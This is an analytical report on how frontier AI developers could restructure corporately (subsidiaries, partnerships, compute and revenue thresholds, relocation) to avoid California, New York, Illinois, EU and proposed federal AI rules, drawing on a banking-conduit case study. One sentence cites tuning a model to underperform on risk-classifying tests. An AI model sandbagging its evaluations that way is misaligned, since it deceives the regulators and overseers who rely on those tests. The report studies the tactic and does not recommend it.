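# Corporate restructuring as a way around frontier AI regulation

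## What frontier AI laws attach to

Frontier AI laws regulate the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train. California's statute took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and is taking full effect in stages. The state laws mostly require developers to publish how they assess and limit the risk of a catastrophe, and to report serious incidents to a state agency. The European act also requires developers to document and secure their models, and to notify the European Commission about the largest ones.

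Each of these laws applies only under narrow conditions, depending on who trained the model, how many arithmetic operations the training took, what the company earned last year, and where the model is on sale. This report calls these conditions triggers. A company can change some triggers by training a weaker model or earning less money, which few companies want to do. It can change others largely on paper and carry on almost as before, by putting the model in a subsidiary, sharing the training with a partner, buying a model that somebody else trained, or selling from another country.

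Changing the legal form or location of an activity, but not its substance, to get lighter regulation is usually called regulatory arbitrage. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a change in substance. A developer that decides against training a very large model has changed its activity and reduced the risk that worried the legislature, while one that trains the same model through two companies has changed only the legal form.

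Few cases of firms avoiding AI laws have been documented. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) studied how firms might avoid the EU AI Act. It found little record of firms doing so yet, so it argued from the text of the act and from older episodes in other industries. The state laws call for the same method, since the oldest has been in effect for less than a year. We can therefore only infer from a clause's wording whether it would let an AI company avoid the law. Records of what car makers or banks did when they faced a similar clause show only that such a move is possible.

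### Avoidance, evasion and avoision

Lawyers distinguish avoidance, which means lawfully arranging one's affairs so that a rule does not apply, from evasion, which means breaking a rule that does. Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that stops at 8 × 10^25 and sells a weaker model is avoiding the law, in a way that legislators have no reason to object to. A developer that uses 2 × 10^26 but tells the regulator it used 9 × 10^25 is evading it. A third developer runs the same 2 × 10^26 programme but splits it between two companies so that neither exceeds the threshold. If the law counts each company's operations separately, the third developer has complied with its wording but defeated its purpose.

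Yew and colleagues call this last kind of conduct "avoision", a term from earlier legal scholarship. They apply it only to behaviour that complies with the letter of the law, runs against its intent, and brings a benefit, such as lower compliance costs.

The test of intent is the hard one to apply, because a law can have several purposes. The EU act's recitals, the numbered explanations before its articles, commit it both to protecting health, safety and fundamental rights and to promoting innovation, so a firm that uses a research exemption can point to one purpose while undercutting the other. California's legislature stated its purpose more clearly in the findings at the start of SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It aimed to track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A company made small by legal restructuring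 therefore has a poor claim to stand outside the law, unlike one that really is small and behind the frontier. But findings impose no duties, so they cannot by themselves make the restructuring a violation.

Court rulings can also move the boundaries. No court had interpreted the EU act when Yew and colleagues wrote, and they accept that rulings may make some of the strategies they describe implausible. They also accept that loopholes sometimes produce useful innovation, so calling a strategy "avoision" does not settle whether anybody has done wrong.

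Strategies for avoiding the EU AI Act can be sorted into three tiers by how much of the act still applies to the firm afterwards. Strategies aimed at the act's scope take the firm out of it entirely. EU rules on genetically modified organisms, for example, led seed producers to breed similar crops with radiation and mutagenic chemicals, methods that fell outside the legal definition. Strategies aimed at exemptions place the firm inside a carve-out, such as those for scientific research and open-source release. Japan did this when it killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption in the whaling rules. Strategies aimed at categories leave the firm regulated, but under a lighter class of rules. Chrysler designed a 2001 car so that US environmental rules would class it as a light truck. Because light trucks carried an import tax, the company imported the cars as passenger vehicles,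 then removed the rear seats to turn them back into light trucks. An AI developer might similarly keep a model just under a compute threshold, or arrange to be the firm that uses a system rather than the one that provides it.

Several of the strategies in the study are technical, such as tuning a model to underperform on the tests that would classify it as risky. Corporate restructuring is organisational, and it works mainly by taking the company outside a law's scope or by making it small enough to fall into a different category.

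### Three state laws with a common core

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, builds its coverage out of four definitions, each resting on the one before.

A foundation model is an AI model that learned from broad data, has a design meant to produce general rather than specialised output, and can adapt to many different tasks. A model must meet all three conditions, so a huge model that only predicts the weather would presumably not qualify. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. For example, a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and then 3 × 10^25 more of reinforcement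 learning has a total of 1.1 × 10^26, so it is a frontier model even though neither stage exceeded the threshold alone.

A frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" such a model and has used, or intends to use, that much computing power on it. Because the definition includes initiating training and intending to use the computing power, it covers a developer from the start of a run, before a finished model exists. The definition counts the person's own computing power, so on one reading a firm that lightly fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model seems to hold a frontier model without being a frontier developer. The law firm Cooley, in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the nearly identical New York law covers them.

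A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries. The statute does not define "control".

The duties follow the same steps. Any frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, but an ordinary frontier developer needs to give only a website, a way to make contact, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. It must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It may not make materially false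 statements about catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

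The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers. They must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, which sets out how they measure and respond to dangerous capabilities, secure unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and govern internal use. They must also add summaries of their risk assessments to the transparency report and send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. A frontier developer that falls below the $500 million threshold is therefore no longer subject to most of the law's requirements, even if its model is unchanged.

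California's legislature expected its definitions to become outdated. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update them. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify this. The department can't change a definition itself, because that takes another statute.

New York's law started with different tests from California's but ended up almost the same. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, defined large developers as those that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million on computing in all. It also covered models derived from a frontier model by knowledge distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). The amendments that Hochul signed on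 27 March 2026 replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test and removed the distillation clause, a yearly independent audit, and a ban on deploying models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The distillation change matters most here because a small model that learned from a large one used to count as a frontier model in its own right, and now only the number of computing operations used in training determines whether a model counts.

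That retreat fits a wider pattern described in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compared state bills through June 2026 and found that the most demanding ones had failed, while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice had become law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the modest approach, arguing that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

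Some provisions that New York kept or added still go beyond California's law. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that names certain owners. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules. The act also exempts Empire AI, a public-private research consortium, and accredited New York colleges and universities doing academic research. A company could try to qualify for this exemption, which California's law does not offer.

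Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, became law on 6 July 2026 and includes the audit requirement that New York had dropped. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance. That duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The duty to have a framework also begins in 2028. The disclosure statement requirement starts in January 2027. Developers must renew the statement every year and whenever a model changes owner, a rare example of a duty in a frontier AI law that is triggered by a sale.

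### The European act

For the most capable models, the relevant part of the EU AI Act is its rules on general-purpose AI models. These rules focus on the provider, which is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. The American definitions depend on who did the training, but under the European one a company that commissions a model from a contractor and sells it under its own name is a provider even though it trained nothing.

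The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, among other duties. It lifts some of these duties for models released under a free and open-source licence, and exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The open-source exceptions do not cover models with "systemic risk", whose providers must also notify the Commission, meet further documentation and cybersecurity requirements, and accept closer oversight from the EU's AI Office.

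A model belongs in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the authorities may judge with indicators and benchmarks. The act presumes a model has such capabilities once the cumulative computation used in training exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The state laws make their threshold part of the definition, so a model trained with less than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model. A model below the EU threshold can still be placed in the class because of its capabilities. The act also has no revenue test for systemic risk, so a company cannot avoid the classification by reducing its revenue.

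| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | In force August 2024, in full effect by 2027 |
| Who is covered | Whoever trained a frontier model or started its training | As in California, minus academic research and Empire AI | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | Provider: whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name |
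| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations, later modifications included | Same | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations creates a presumption of systemic risk |
| Revenue test for heavier duties | More than $500 million in the preceding calendar year, with affiliates | Same | Same | None |
| Territory | No express limit | Models developed, deployed or operating wholly or partly in New York | Levi and colleagues list no territorial test | Models placed on the EU market, wherever the provider sits |
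| Main duties | Transparency report; incident reports in 15 days; for large developers, a published framework and risk summaries | As in California, but incident reports in 72 hours and a disclosure statement for large developers | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers | Copyright policy and documentation; for systemic risk, notice to the Commission, security and closer oversight |

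### Federal law

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no statute on frontier models, though there was a federal executive order and a bill in committee.

Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued on 2 June 2026, companies may choose to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

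The details are in a separate review framework. The administration finished it in August, an official told CBS News (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026), but had still not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). On 13 October, Conner (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026) said it was unknown which models the framework covers and who has access to it. Conner nevertheless calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system, which is hard to reconcile with a voluntary scheme unless companies feel unable to decline.

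The framework's trigger is secret, so a company that does not know which models are covered cannot restructure to avoid it. But Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the large companies had read the framework, while open-source developers had mostly had no preview. If that is still so, the companies best able to restructure are also the ones that know which models the framework covers.

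In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft covered workforce training, AI literacy and international standards, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), but developers paid most attention to its chapter on frontier models. That chapter adopted much of the states' approach, including a $500 million revenue test. In exchange, it proposed that federal law preempt, or displace, state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

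Seven weeks later, the same sponsors and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill with a more limited preemption clause. Capitol Releases reported that Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps 10^26 operations as its definition of a frontier model but classifies developers differently from the state laws. The bill defines a large frontier developer as one that, with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI-related development spending over the preceding 36 months. For a very large developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. A laboratory that has spent $3 billion in three years and earned $60 million would be a large frontier developer under the bill, but an ordinary one with few duties under the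 state laws.

Larger developers would have more duties. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists transparency reports for every frontier developer; a framework, registration and a yearly audit for large ones; and continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation for very large ones. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days provisionally and 90 days by a final order, renewable on a fresh finding. A new Under Secretary could raise the coverage thresholds by regulation, which would spare small firms as costs rise, but could not lower them as better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing.

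The sponsors' summary is slightly puzzling on state law. It describes a ban on "new substantive obligations" about catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but its examples of what the clause targets are the California, New York and Illinois statutes, which the three governors had already signed. If the clause does displace those laws, most of the table above would matter much less to a company deciding how to organise itself.

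The bill, H.R. 9925, went to committee on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of September. It lapses with the current Congress in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the change could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight without ending the patchwork of state laws. A company planning a reorganisation in December 2026 should therefore plan around the state and European triggers and allow for a federal test that may be based on spending instead of revenue.

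### The five elements of a trigger

Each of these triggers consists of a person, a model, a quantity, a place and a date. A law covers a developer only when all five match, so a developer can avoid that law by changing any one of them. But the elements differ from law to law. A developer that leaves New York can still meet the California trigger, and one that keeps its revenue down can still meet the European one.

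The person is the element that company lawyers can alter most directly, because they routinely create legal persons. A company can set up a subsidiary and make it the developer. Acquisitions can also change who the person is, as can licence-and-hire deals, in which a buyer licenses a company's technology and hires its key staff without buying the company. The American definitions cover a person who "has trained" the model or started its training, so read literally they do not cover somebody who bought it afterwards. In a partnership, one company can train the model and another sell it, which raises the question of which is the provider under European law. When a developer rents computing power, another company owns the machines, and California's definitions do not mention that company.

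Frontier AI laws attach partly to the model, so a good deal depends on where one model ends and the next begins. A developer can affect that boundary by splitting a training programme into several models, training a small model on a large one's outputs, or selling model weights to a buyer who keeps modifying them. The state laws count modifications that "the developer" makes to an earlier model, but do not specify what happens when the earlier model came from a different developer.

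Frontier AI laws apply according to two kinds of quantity, computing operations and money. Dividing training compute among models or companies affects the count of operations. The money counted depends on ownership, because the state laws add up the revenue of affiliates. Moving sales to a sister company therefore leaves the total unchanged, but moving them to a partner outside the group may reduce it.

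Of the elements in the table, territorial reach varies most. New York's law covers frontier models developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state. California's act has no territorial clause, and Cooley notes that the state's courts generally presume that California law does not apply outside California. The EU act applies to whatever a provider places on the EU market. Relocating or renting computers in another jurisdiction can change this element, but a company that wants European customers would still be selling in the EU.

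Frontier AI laws also attach to dates. Under the state laws, a developer's revenue in one calendar year determines its status in the next. A start-up that earns $300 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027 remains an ordinary frontier developer throughout 2027, however capable its model, and becomes a large one on 1 January 2028. Its first Illinois audit duty would begin at the end of March 2028. The FRONTIER Act would shorten the lag by recalculating on the first day of every month. Deployment dates matter too, because a developer's transparency report is due when it deploys a model. California's definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to a third party mainly for development or evaluation, so partners could pass a frontier model back and forth for those purposes for months before anyone owed a public report. The timing of an acquisition also matters, since a buyer can choose to close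 before, during or after a training run.

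## When restructuring is worth its cost

A developer that can restructure to avoid a regulatory trigger on paper still has to pay for lawyers and contracts, and to work in a more awkward way. *Regulatory Arbitrage*, an article by Victor Fleischer, then a law professor at the University of Colorado, explains when firms accept such burdens. Its abstract appears in TaxProf Blog's *Fleischer* (2010). In Fleischer's account, when the law's treatment of a deal doesn't match its economics, the parties rearrange the deal to get the cheaper treatment while keeping its economics more or less intact.

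Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, repeats Fleischer's example of a company that would be best governed as a Delaware corporation but incorporates in Bermuda to save tax. Its business stays the same, but its shareholders give up some protection against bad management. Fleischer calls this kind of planning "perfectly rational" as long as the saving exceeds the added transaction costs.

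Fleischer also lists what holds firms back: legal rules against avoidance, transaction costs, lawyers' concern for their professional reputation, ethics, and the political goodwill a company needs when it wants something from government. He thinks professional and ethical scruples may have almost no effect in practice. Pollman adds the loss of public approval and the fact that moving to another jurisdiction changes many laws at once. A company that incorporates elsewhere to escape one law may also lose access to investors or staff it wanted to keep.

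One inequality captures most of this. A firm gains by restructuring when

S > T + L + R + B

with every term measured over the same period:

- S is the regulatory saving: what the firm would have spent on complying, minus what it still has to spend after the change.
- T is the transaction cost of lawyers, tax advice, negotiation and keeping watch on any partner.
- L is the expected legal cost: the chance that a regulator or court disregards the arrangement, multiplied by the resulting bill.
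- R is the reputational and political cost, such as lost customers or colder relations with officials.
- B is the business cost of working in a worse form, for example with engineers in two companies who cannot freely share code.

A firm with several possible steps keeps taking them until the next one would cost more than it saves.

Competition doesn't eliminate the savings from restructuring. In financial markets, traders who buy an asset where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive push the two prices together, which eliminates their profit. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, argues that regulatory arbitrage doesn't close the gap in cost, which lasts as long as the difference in regulation. Amazon, for instance, avoided sales tax for its first fifteen years, which by Pollman's account gave it a price advantage of 8–10% over local shops. Such an advantage usually ends when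 the law changes.

### How states respond

In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model regulation as a repeated game between a government and the companies it might regulate. The government moves first, deciding whether to regulate. If it does, it normally starts with conduct inside its own borders, where enforcement is cheapest.

The company then complies, withdraws from the market, or moves the regulated activity abroad while still selling to the same customers. Lancieri and colleagues call the last option "evasion", although it is often lawful and the previous section called it regulatory arbitrage. Google did this with Google Books, scanning the books in the United States, where the fair-use defence protected the copying, and showing the results to readers in Europe.

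The government can then tolerate the move or extend the reach of its law. The US Congress extended its law in 2018, after an appeals court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in European data centres. The CLOUD Act now lets American authorities demand data from US companies wherever they keep it. Companies and the government keep responding to each other until they settle into one of four states: no regulation, general compliance, a mixture of compliance and evasion, or withdrawal.

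The model is about geography, but the same reasoning applies to corporate form, because a legislature can extend a law to other companies in the same corporate group just as it can extend one across a border. A company deciding whether to restructure should therefore estimate how long the gap in the law will stay open. If a new structure costs $30 million to set up and saves $10 million a year, the gap has to last more than three years for the company to come out ahead. New York's new AI office can write rules without the legislature, though it is unclear whether it can redefine who is covered. California needs a new statute to change its definitions, so a gap there may last longer.

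A government's response may also lead the company to restructure again. Apple put billions of dollars of profit into subsidiaries that exploited differences between US and Irish tax law, and when Ireland cracked down, Apple moved the arrangement to Jersey.

Lancieri and colleagues think that evasion is "relatively rare", partly because firms expect governments to retaliate. In a ProMarket article, however, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold write that some companies often evade a regulation while others comply. Neither statement is based on a count of cases, so the model is better for working out what would make evasion worthwhile than for predicting how often AI companies will try it.

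### Penalties and compliance costs

The American penalties are small. *California Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (Counsel Stack, 2025) sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. It applies to large frontier developers, so a company that restructured to leave that class would also escape the penalty. Illinois allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The March 2026 amendments lowered New York's limits to the same amounts, from $10 million and $30 million.

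California's legislators also started higher, reducing the maximum from $10 million while the bill was before them, according to a California Assembly analysis. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set penalties of up to 10% of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that cost $400 million to train, the maximum would have been $40 million for a first violation and $120 million for later ones.

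The European figures are much larger. Article 101 of the EU AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with $20 billion in turnover could be fined up to $600 million. The act's top fine, which Yew and colleagues cite, is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but it applies to prohibited uses of AI.

A heavy fine raises L, because the company risks more if a regulator disregards its new structure. A light fine limits S, because a company that cared only about money could ignore the rule and pay the fine. Restructuring can never save it more than the combined harm of the fines, litigation and embarrassment from an open breach. At $1 million a violation, the embarrassment probably matters more than the fine.

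Estimates of the cost of compliance are rougher. Yew and colleagues cite figures of up to €400,000 to bring an AI system or model into line with the EU act, and up to 17% on top of development costs. If both maximums described the same project, its development budget would be about €2.4 million, far less than the cost of a frontier model, so it would be a mistake to estimate the cost of compliance as 17% of a billion-dollar training budget.

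Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the burden of the state laws qualitatively. Developers that already comply in California and New York will need only modest adjustments for Illinois until the audit duty begins in 2028. The audit is more intrusive than publishing a document because the auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, must assess the company's internal controls and must list any material departures from the law. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Latham & Watkins also expects a shortage of qualified auditors at first, since financial auditors may know little about AI safety and safety researchers may never have done an audit. That could make the early audits expensive.

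### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer releases one frontier model a year, and each model adds $100 million a month to its profit from release until the next model replaces it. The developer could escape a rule completely by moving training to a company outside its group. Over three years, the move would cost $15 million in lawyers, tax advice and contracts, $9 million in lost goodwill and $24 million in slower work. There is also a 10% chance that a regulator disregards the structure and leaves the developer with a $20 million bill, which adds an expected $2 million and brings the expected total to $50 million.

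| Rule (all figures invented) | Cost of complying, per year | Saving over three years | Gain from restructuring, after its $50 million cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | $2 million | $6 million | −$44 million |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | $5 million | $15 million | −$35 million |
| Wait two months before each release | $200 million | $600 million | +$550 million |

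The company should publish the framework and pay the auditor rather than restructure, but it has a strong reason to restructure to avoid the waiting period. These conclusions don't depend much on the exact numbers. Restructuring to avoid the audit would pay off only if the audit cost more than about $17 million a year, whereas a waiting period of just over five days would be enough to justify it. Even with a 50% chance that the regulator would disregard the structure before the first release and impose the wait anyway, restructuring would save an expected $300 million and cost about $58 million.

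The cost of a delay grows with what the model earns, while writing a framework or hosting an auditor costs roughly the same whatever the model earns. If each release added only $5 million a month, a two-month wait would cost $30 million over three years, and the company would accept the delay. Companies with the most valuable models therefore have the strongest incentive to restructure around a rule that delays releases, and they are probably the ones the legislature most wants to cover. Capital rules had a similar effect on banks. The cost of those rules grew with the loans a bank held, and banks moved many of those loans into separate vehicles.

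Avoiding a delay also pays off sooner than avoiding an audit. The savings from avoiding an audit are small each year and end when the legislature closes the gap, whereas a company that avoids a two-month wait gains the $200 million after one release and keeps it even if the legislature closes the gap the following year.

None of the three state laws imposes a waiting period. The closest federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which would let officials suspend a dangerous model. A 90-day suspension would cost the invented developer about $300 million. But if the company estimated a 2% chance of suspension each year, the expected cost would be $6 million a year, close to the cost of the audit. A rarely used suspension power therefore gives a company much less reason to restructure than a waiting period on every release would.

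The example leaves out a common situation, in which the company is reorganising anyway. Suppose it is already setting up a joint venture to share computing costs and can draft the contracts in two ways, one of which keeps it below a threshold. The joint venture would cause the slower work and the loss of goodwill under either draft. If the extra legal work costs $3 million and the legal risk another $2 million, even the $6 million saving on the safety framework exceeds the added cost. Light duties are unlikely to cause a reorganisation, but they could easily influence the form of one that is happening for other reasons.

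### Whether AI companies will bother

There is a good case that frontier developers won't restructure to avoid the current laws. The duties are light, and the largest developers supported some of them. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois bill, which passed the state House unanimously. OpenAI has also endorsed the common core of the three state laws as the basis for a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A company that publicly backed a law would look bad if it then reorganised to escape it.

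This support is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because companies have reason to support a light law if they expect a heavier one otherwise. We can infer little from it about how they would treat a rule that delayed their releases. When California's legislature passed its more demanding bill in 2024, tech companies pressed the governor to veto it, and Lancieri and colleagues attribute the veto to that pressure. Lobbying can be cheaper than restructuring, and if it succeeds, it removes the rule for the whole industry.

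Investors and customers may also be reluctant to deal with a company whose most valuable model belongs to an obscure affiliate. The best evidence for this kind of harm is Pollman's account of Uber, which kept its prices down partly by classifying drivers as contractors. In 2017 London's transport authority refused to renew Uber's licence, citing software that Uber had used elsewhere to hide from officials. Uber won a shorter licence on appeal in 2018, after agreeing to new local leadership and an independent board for its British operations. That year New York City capped the number of ride-hailing cars and set a minimum wage that raised drivers' pay by about 23%.

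But Uber was also facing accusations of sexual harassment and stolen trade secrets, so it is hard to say how much of the backlash came from its legal strategy. Pollman's evidence is mostly about the public and regulators, with little about investors. Pollman also points out that public disapproval works only if people can see what the company is doing. A company that restructures its way out of the large-developer category will not have to file the ownership statements that New York and Illinois require.

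There is little evidence on whether companies have restructured to avoid frontier AI laws. The clearest reactions to European regulation that Lancieri and colleagues report are decisions by Apple and Meta to hold back some AI models from Europe, which involved no change of corporate form. Neither their article nor the study by Yew and colleagues describes a company that reorganised itself to escape a frontier AI law, but both date from 2025, before any of the state laws took effect.

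Restructuring to avoid regulation would be hard to recognise. AI companies set up subsidiaries, form partnerships and buy each other's technology for reasons of tax, finance and competition law, and a company that chose a structure partly to stay under a threshold would have little reason to admit it. Internal documents would be the best evidence. Without them, an outsider could look for a structure that made little commercial sense apart from avoiding the rule, or for a reorganisation that closed just before the end of the calendar year whose revenue decides the company's regulatory status.

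## Subsidiaries and size thresholds

A company can often change its regulatory status without changing its business, either by moving an activity into a separate company or by keeping its figures just below a rule's size threshold. Lawyers can register a subsidiary in a few days. The law then treats it as a person with its own contracts, debts and duties, even if a parent owns every share and the same executives run both. A rule that binds the subsidiary doesn't automatically bind the parent, and one company's revenue doesn't automatically count as the other's.

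Legislators can close part of this gap by adding up the figures for the whole corporate group, as California does for revenue. Companies then have a reason to dispute which entities belong to the group. Banks have had such disputes for decades, under rules that cost them far more than any AI law has so far cost a developer.

### Lending through separate companies

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. In the early 2000s the requirement was about 8% of an ordinary loan. Capital costs more than borrowed money, so a bank that can lend with less of it makes more profit on each loan.

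Large banks did this through companies called conduits. A bank, known as the sponsor, set up and managed the conduit, which bought loans, mortgage securities and other assets that typically took three to five years to pay off. The conduit raised the money by selling asset-backed commercial paper, mainly to money market funds. This debt usually fell due within 30 days, and the conduit repaid it by selling new paper. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) reports that investors held about $650 billion of this paper at the start of 2004 and $1.3 trillion by July 2007, when US Treasury bills came to about $940 billion.

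Investors would not have lent to a shell company on these terms without a guarantee from the bank. Under a credit guarantee, the bank repaid maturing paper whatever had happened to the conduit's assets, so US regulators required it to hold as much capital as if it owned them. Under a liquidity guarantee, the bank had to pay only if the assets were not in default. Regulators assumed that this covered only the risk of lenders temporarily refusing to fund sound assets, and at first they required no capital for it.

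Banks then defined default so that investors could almost always be repaid before it happened. It usually meant a downgrade below investment grade or a rate of missed payments above a set level, and both tend to develop slowly. Half of the outstanding paper had a maturity of 28 days or less, so investors who saw trouble coming could decline to renew and collect from the bank before the assets had officially defaulted. The two guarantees protected investors about equally well, but only the credit guarantee required the bank to hold full capital.

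The arrangement nearly ended after the energy company Enron, which had hidden debt in similar vehicles, went bankrupt in late 2001. In 2003 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting rules, told banks to put conduits on their balance sheets. Growth in commercial paper had already stalled while the board was reviewing the rules. But in July 2004 bank regulators permanently let banks exclude those assets from their risk-based capital calculations, and set the capital requirement for a liquidity guarantee at a tenth of the requirement for owning the assets. A bank that guaranteed a $10 billion portfolio needed about $80 million of capital, instead of the $800 million it would have needed to own the assets.

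Banks also had to pass a simpler test of capital against total assets, and the accounting rules still determined which assets counted. Under those rules, a bank could keep a conduit off its balance sheet by selling the conduit's expected loss to an outsider. Expected loss is the probability of default multiplied by the loss if there is a default. Because defaults had been rare, one estimate put it at 0.1% of a conduit's assets. Banks sold this small expected loss and kept the risk of a large one. Citibank restructured two conduits this way, with $93 billion of paper between them, and left less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet.

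Commercial paper began growing again in late 2004, which suggests that banks were responding to the capital rules, but the timing alone could be a coincidence. Acharya and colleagues therefore tested whether banks that were short of capital used conduits more. They matched Moody's ratings reports on conduits from 2001 to 2009 with the accounts of 126 American and European banks with more than $50 billion in assets. For each bank and year up to 2006, they compared the ratio of guaranteed paper to equity with the ratio of equity to total assets, controlling for size, profitability, funding and permanent differences between banks.

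Banks with lower equity ratios backed more commercial paper. A one-standard-deviation increase in the equity ratio was associated with a fall in conduit exposure of about 10 percentage points, or 40% of the average. There was no such relationship for credit guarantees, which saved no capital. This makes it harder to argue that weakly capitalized banks simply liked the investments. Banks in Spain and Portugal, where regulators required full capital for conduits, sponsored none.

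The relationship was weak and statistically insignificant when the researchers used the regulatory capital ratio instead of the plain equity ratio. They had expected this, because banks were using conduits to keep the regulatory ratio looking healthy. Their explanation is plausible, but it means that the regulatory ratio could hardly have counted against their hypothesis, so the support for it comes from the equity ratio and the credit-guarantee comparison.

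Their estimate of the profits supports the same conclusion. Conduits earned sponsors about 0.1% of assets a year, while holding full capital against those assets would have cost about 0.4%. These figures are rough because only a few banks published their conduit income, but if they are about right, conduits would have lost money without the regulatory saving.

On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities, and investors stopped renewing conduit paper. The amount outstanding fell to $833 billion by December, and the banks had to honour their guarantees. No investor with a credit or liquidity guarantee lost anything, and only 2.5% of all paper had defaulted by the end of 2008. Acharya and colleagues estimate that sponsors lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, while outside investors lost at most about $5 billion. These totals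 assume loss rates of 5% and 15%, since the real rates were not public, but the split between sponsors and investors is based on the record of who was repaid.

Sachsen Landesbank, a German state-owned bank, was the first sponsor to need a bailout, eight days after the run began. Full capital against its conduits would have equaled 80% of its equity.

The accounting and capital rules both changed afterwards. In June 2009 the accounting board replaced the expected-loss calculation with a test of power. A company must now consolidate a vehicle if it can direct the activities that matter most to the vehicle's performance and could bear significant losses or receive significant benefits from it. Selling a thin slice of expected loss therefore no longer avoids consolidation. In January 2010 the US regulators withdrew the 2004 exclusion, and consolidated conduits began to count towards capital requirements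 after a transition period. The Basel Committee, which sets international bank standards, raised the weight on short-term liquidity guarantees from 20% to 50%. These changes came about seven years after the accounting board first tried to bring conduits onto bank balance sheets.

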